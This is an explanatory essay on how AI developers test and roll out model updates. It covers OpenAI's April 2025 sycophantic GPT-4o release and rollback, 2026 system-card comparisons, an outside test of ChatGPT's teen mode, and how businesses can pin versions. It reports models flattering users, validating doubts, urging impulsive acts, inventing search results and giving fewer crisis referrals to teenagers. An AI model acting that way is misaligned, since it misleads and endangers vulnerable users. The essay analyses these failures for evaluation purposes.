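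A simple example shows how harmless changes can do damage in combination. Suppose a user wants to resign tonight after an argument with their boss. The main reward scores a reply that suggests sleeping on it 0.3 higher than one that cheers them on. Two new rewards each score the cheering reply 0.2 higher. With either one added, the cautious reply still wins by 0.1. With both, the cheering reply wins by 0.1, and training makes it more and more probable. Removing either reward would solve the problem, so neither is the sole cause. (The numbers are invented, and not all of OpenAI's changes were rewards.)

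Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, so a developer can't test every combination, but it can test the one it plans to release. OpenAI did this, and the results looked good. Events then moved quickly:

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night |
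| Monday 28 April | Began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, because people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### What each check can miss

Offline tests find only the faults they are designed to detect. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not test for it. Even if a test had detected sycophancy, OpenAI might still have launched the update, because the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its results on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

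People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to each new version before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the April version felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Testers can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one conversation in a hundred, they need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

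A vague impression is hard to weigh against good scores. Developers can ask the uneasy testers for examples, write similar prompts and count how often each version shows the fault. "It feels off" might then become "it praises a bad plan in 30% of cases, up from 10%", which a manager can act on.

In its A/B tests, OpenAI compares the old and new versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI launched the April version because the users who tried it seemed to like it. But people often like being agreed with, so a larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. The trial was also not independent of the training, because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI then counted as a sign of success.

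An A/B test also reveals little about the few people a safety update is meant to help, because average satisfaction could rise while those people got worse replies. The test could count against a good update, since users with delusions may give a thumbs-down to a model that stops agreeing with them.

After the April failure, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. Volunteers could explain what they dislike instead of only clicking thumbs-down. But they are likely to be enthusiasts, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up.

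In a staged rollout, the developer gives the update to a growing share of users and pauses to check for problems. OpenAI's April release reached all users about a day after the first ones received it, and most of the monitoring came afterwards. If OpenAI had held it at 5% of users until Sunday, only a twentieth as many people would have had the sycophantic version. However, a rare fault takes longer to show up in a smaller group.

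These checks are unlikely to detect harm that builds up over months, such as emotional reliance, and the version responsible may have been replaced by the time the harm appears. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant received updates in May and June 2026, and GPT-5.6 replaced it in ChatGPT in August. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of its safety reports, lists an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and another to Luna on 29 October.

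OpenAI responded to the April failure by promising to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good. This gives testers who have concerns much more influence than they had in April. But there is no fixed threshold, so somebody still has to decide when those concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

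### Withdrawing an update

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so quickly. The full rollback took longer because the company had to move all its traffic to the old version without disrupting the service. Using both made sense because a new prompt can restrain a model for a day or two but doesn't remove the tendencies it learned in training.

A rollback also removes an update's improvements. Rolling back the April update lost some memory improvements and fresher data, which was a minor loss. Withdrawing a safety-only update can do far more harm because the unsafe behaviour returns. If OpenAI had withdrawn its October 2025 update because users found it cold, it would also have lost the improvement in the model's replies to people in distress.

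The developer may have better choices than keeping or withdrawing the whole update. It could return most conversations to the old version and send only the dangerous ones to the new one. It could also keep the new version and try to restore its warmth with a system prompt while training a replacement. These decisions are easier if the developer has kept the old weights and agreed before release which findings would trigger a withdrawal. Without that agreement, the people who spent months on the update will be deciding whether the complaints are serious enough to withdraw it.

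### How OpenAI compared versions in August 2026

A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that a developer publishes with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the card for two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August: GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the update's aims as more focused answers, fewer factual mistakes and a more consistent tone. OpenAI also added safety training for users under 18.

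The card compares Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The test cases are deliberately difficult, and each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy. "Simulated" marks long conversations in which a simulated user tried to draw out bad replies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's verdict, June to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
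| Self-harm, simulated | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | Significant decline |
| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | Significant decline |
| Gore | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | Significant decline |
| Emotional reliance, simulated | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | Comparable |
| Mental health, simulated | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | Comparable |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | Comparable |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | Comparable |

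OpenAI released Sol despite the three declines. For sexual content, it pointed to a safeguard outside the model that is meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. It also limits sexual content and gore further for anyone it believes is under 18. For self-harm, it said online trials showed no increase in undesirable replies, and that it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

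The argument about self-harm is the weakest of these. In the simulated conversations, the share of replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The trial results may be accurate for ordinary users, but dangerous conversations are so rare that a trial could easily miss a tripling in bad replies. OpenAI gave no figures for the trials, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were large enough to detect such an increase.

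Whether an update looks like an improvement also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Sol, the August model, did worse on self-harm than the June version but better than the May version, which broke policy in 14.8% of replies. If OpenAI had skipped the June update, Sol would have looked like an improvement.

The card also introduced separate tests for users under 18. The eating disorder score rose from 0.635 for the June version to 0.808 for Sol, while the emotional reliance score fell from 0.937 to 0.921. OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on any of these tests. If the cases were independent, a rise of 0.17 could be non-significant only if each version was tested on about 50 cases or fewer. A test that small could also miss an equally large drop. The card doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't check the sample size.

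#### Which general abilities the cards cover

The August card reports results for two general abilities, factual accuracy and health advice. On three sets of prompts chosen because models often get them wrong, Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, Sol's score rose from 38.4 to 54.0.

Two-thirds of the gain OpenAI reports on the main HealthBench test comes from Sol's shorter replies, which averaged 1,514 characters instead of 1,922. The reported score rose from 51.4 to 55.0 after correcting for the advantage that rubrics give to longer replies. Without that correction, it rose only from 50.9 to 52.1.

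This adjustment could hide damage from a safety update. It adds 2.99 points for every 500 characters a reply is short of 2,000, so a 100-character refusal would gain about 11 points. If an update replaced some full answers with short refusals, the adjusted score would understate the loss. A developer should look at both the adjusted and unadjusted scores and count refusals separately.

The card has no section on general mathematics, everyday programming, following instructions, over-refusal or the quality of ordinary conversation. It does assess biology, cybersecurity and AI research, but only to find out whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI ran those tests at the highest reasoning effort and the safety tests at the lowest, which most people use. Because the settings differ, readers can't use the two sets of results to work out how much ability ordinary users lost in exchange for greater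 safety.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card published on 7 October, covers more of what users would notice. It keeps HealthBench, the simulated mental health conversations and the tests for users under 18, and adds MentalHealthBench and tests of whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users. One of these added tests involves a broken search tool. A model that invents results when its search fails is unreliable, and a mathematics score wouldn't reveal this.

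### An outside test of ChatGPT's teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features for accounts that it knows or believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. It repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts once they had the new mode. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch.

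Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before. But Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes declines in other kinds of crisis support:

| Reply to a teenager who needed help | Before teen mode | After teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
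| Referred them to a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |

The hotline figures cover only prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT after the launch and found that it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the organisation considered warranted across the mental health conditions tested. ChatGPT also scored below the required 95% on three of the five severe harms that the organisation treats as red lines.

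These declines, including the drop in hotline referrals, may have come from teen mode, a change of model or both. The first round of testing took place in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with the GPT-5.6 models from 6 August. Most of the first round therefore probably tested the old model, and the second round the new one. Separating the two effects would have required testing the new model on teenagers' accounts between 6 and 18 August.

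OpenAI's self-harm score for users under 18 rose slightly with the new model, from 0.977 to 0.987. This doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI checked whether replies broke its teen safety standards, while the testers checked whether replies named a hotline. A kind reply that told a teenager to speak to a parent might pass OpenAI's test and fail the testers' test.

The decline may be partly a side effect of a change OpenAI intended. It had trained the August models to encourage teenagers in difficulty to turn to parents, teachers, counsellors and other trusted people, and the models may have begun to suggest those people instead of a hotline. This would still be a regression, because nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it wanted fewer hotline referrals. It would matter most to teenagers who have no adult they can trust.

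The size of the change is also uncertain. If the prompts were independent, a fall from 33% to 23% would be statistically significant only with at least about 150 marked prompts in each round. There were more than 4,000 prompts in total, so each round may well have had that many, but neither account gives the number.

The testers also found failures that don't depend on the comparison. On new accounts linked to a parent's account, they discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The testers received only four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler says the testers also saw failures well after that. In another test, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults,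 with hints that the user was a teenager. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to teen mode, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13.

Testing the model alone would not have found these problems, because they arise in the systems around it. For example, a model with perfect scores on OpenAI's tests for under-18s does little to protect a 13-year-old if the system treats their account as an adult's.

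The two accounts aren't independent, since Fowler works with the Common Sense Media institute that ran the tests. The institute also takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control. The institute and OpenAI could most clearly resolve their disagreement by scoring the same replies.

### How business users can test an update

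A business that builds a product on a model can often test an update before switching to it. Developers commonly let business customers "pin" a version, which means requesting that exact version through the API and continuing to use it for a time. ChatGPT app users, however, usually get the new model when OpenAI releases it.

Suppose a charity runs a chat service for people claiming bereavement benefits. It could test an update like this:

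1. Save a few hundred typical requests, together with the system prompt and settings the service uses.
2. Run them twice on the pinned version, to see how many answers change without an update.
3. Run them on the new version, and look for changes beyond that normal variation.
4. Let a program check the benefit calculations, and have staff read the replies to grieving people without knowing which version wrote them.
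5. Switch only if the results are acceptable, and keep the old version available for as long as the developer offers it.

The charity's test can reveal losses that the developer's tests miss, because it covers the exact task the charity's users need. An update might leave the model's average score in mathematics unchanged but make it refuse to discuss funeral costs. A few hundred requests are enough to catch a fault like that if it happens often, but too few to detect a small decline in quality.

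Pinning a model version can mean missing safety improvements. A business that stayed on the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant to avoid disruption would have missed the June version's much better handling of self-harm. For a charity that talks to bereaved people, that improvement could easily outweigh a slight change in tone.

A pin also needs to identify an exact version, because a model's name may not. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but left the July version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work. It said it had tuned the new version for everyday chat. This sensibly kept a conversational update from affecting programmers, but it left two different models with the same name. Even an exact pin may not cover the filters and software around the model, so the charity should repeat its test from time to time, even when no update has been announced.

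### What outsiders cannot see

An outside tester can see that replies have changed, but usually can't tell why. The cause might be new weights, a different system prompt, a router or a filter. The developer can test each of these separately. Common Sense Media could test only the whole product, so it can't say whether the new model or teen mode reduced the hotline referrals.

Outsiders can't see how much evidence the developer had. OpenAI's August card gives scores to three decimal places but omits the number of conversations behind them, the results for individual items and the size of the online trials. Publishing how many items on each test changed from fail to pass, and how many from pass to fail, would let others check the claims of "no significant difference" without exposing private conversations.

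The decision is also mostly hidden. The public knows that testers had doubts about the April 2025 version because the release went wrong and OpenAI explained why. There is usually no such account when a release goes well or does harm that nobody notices. System cards describe the models that a company chose to release, so they can't show how often the company rejected an update because of its personality or reliability. OpenAI's promise to block launches on those grounds may or may not have stopped bad updates since 2025.
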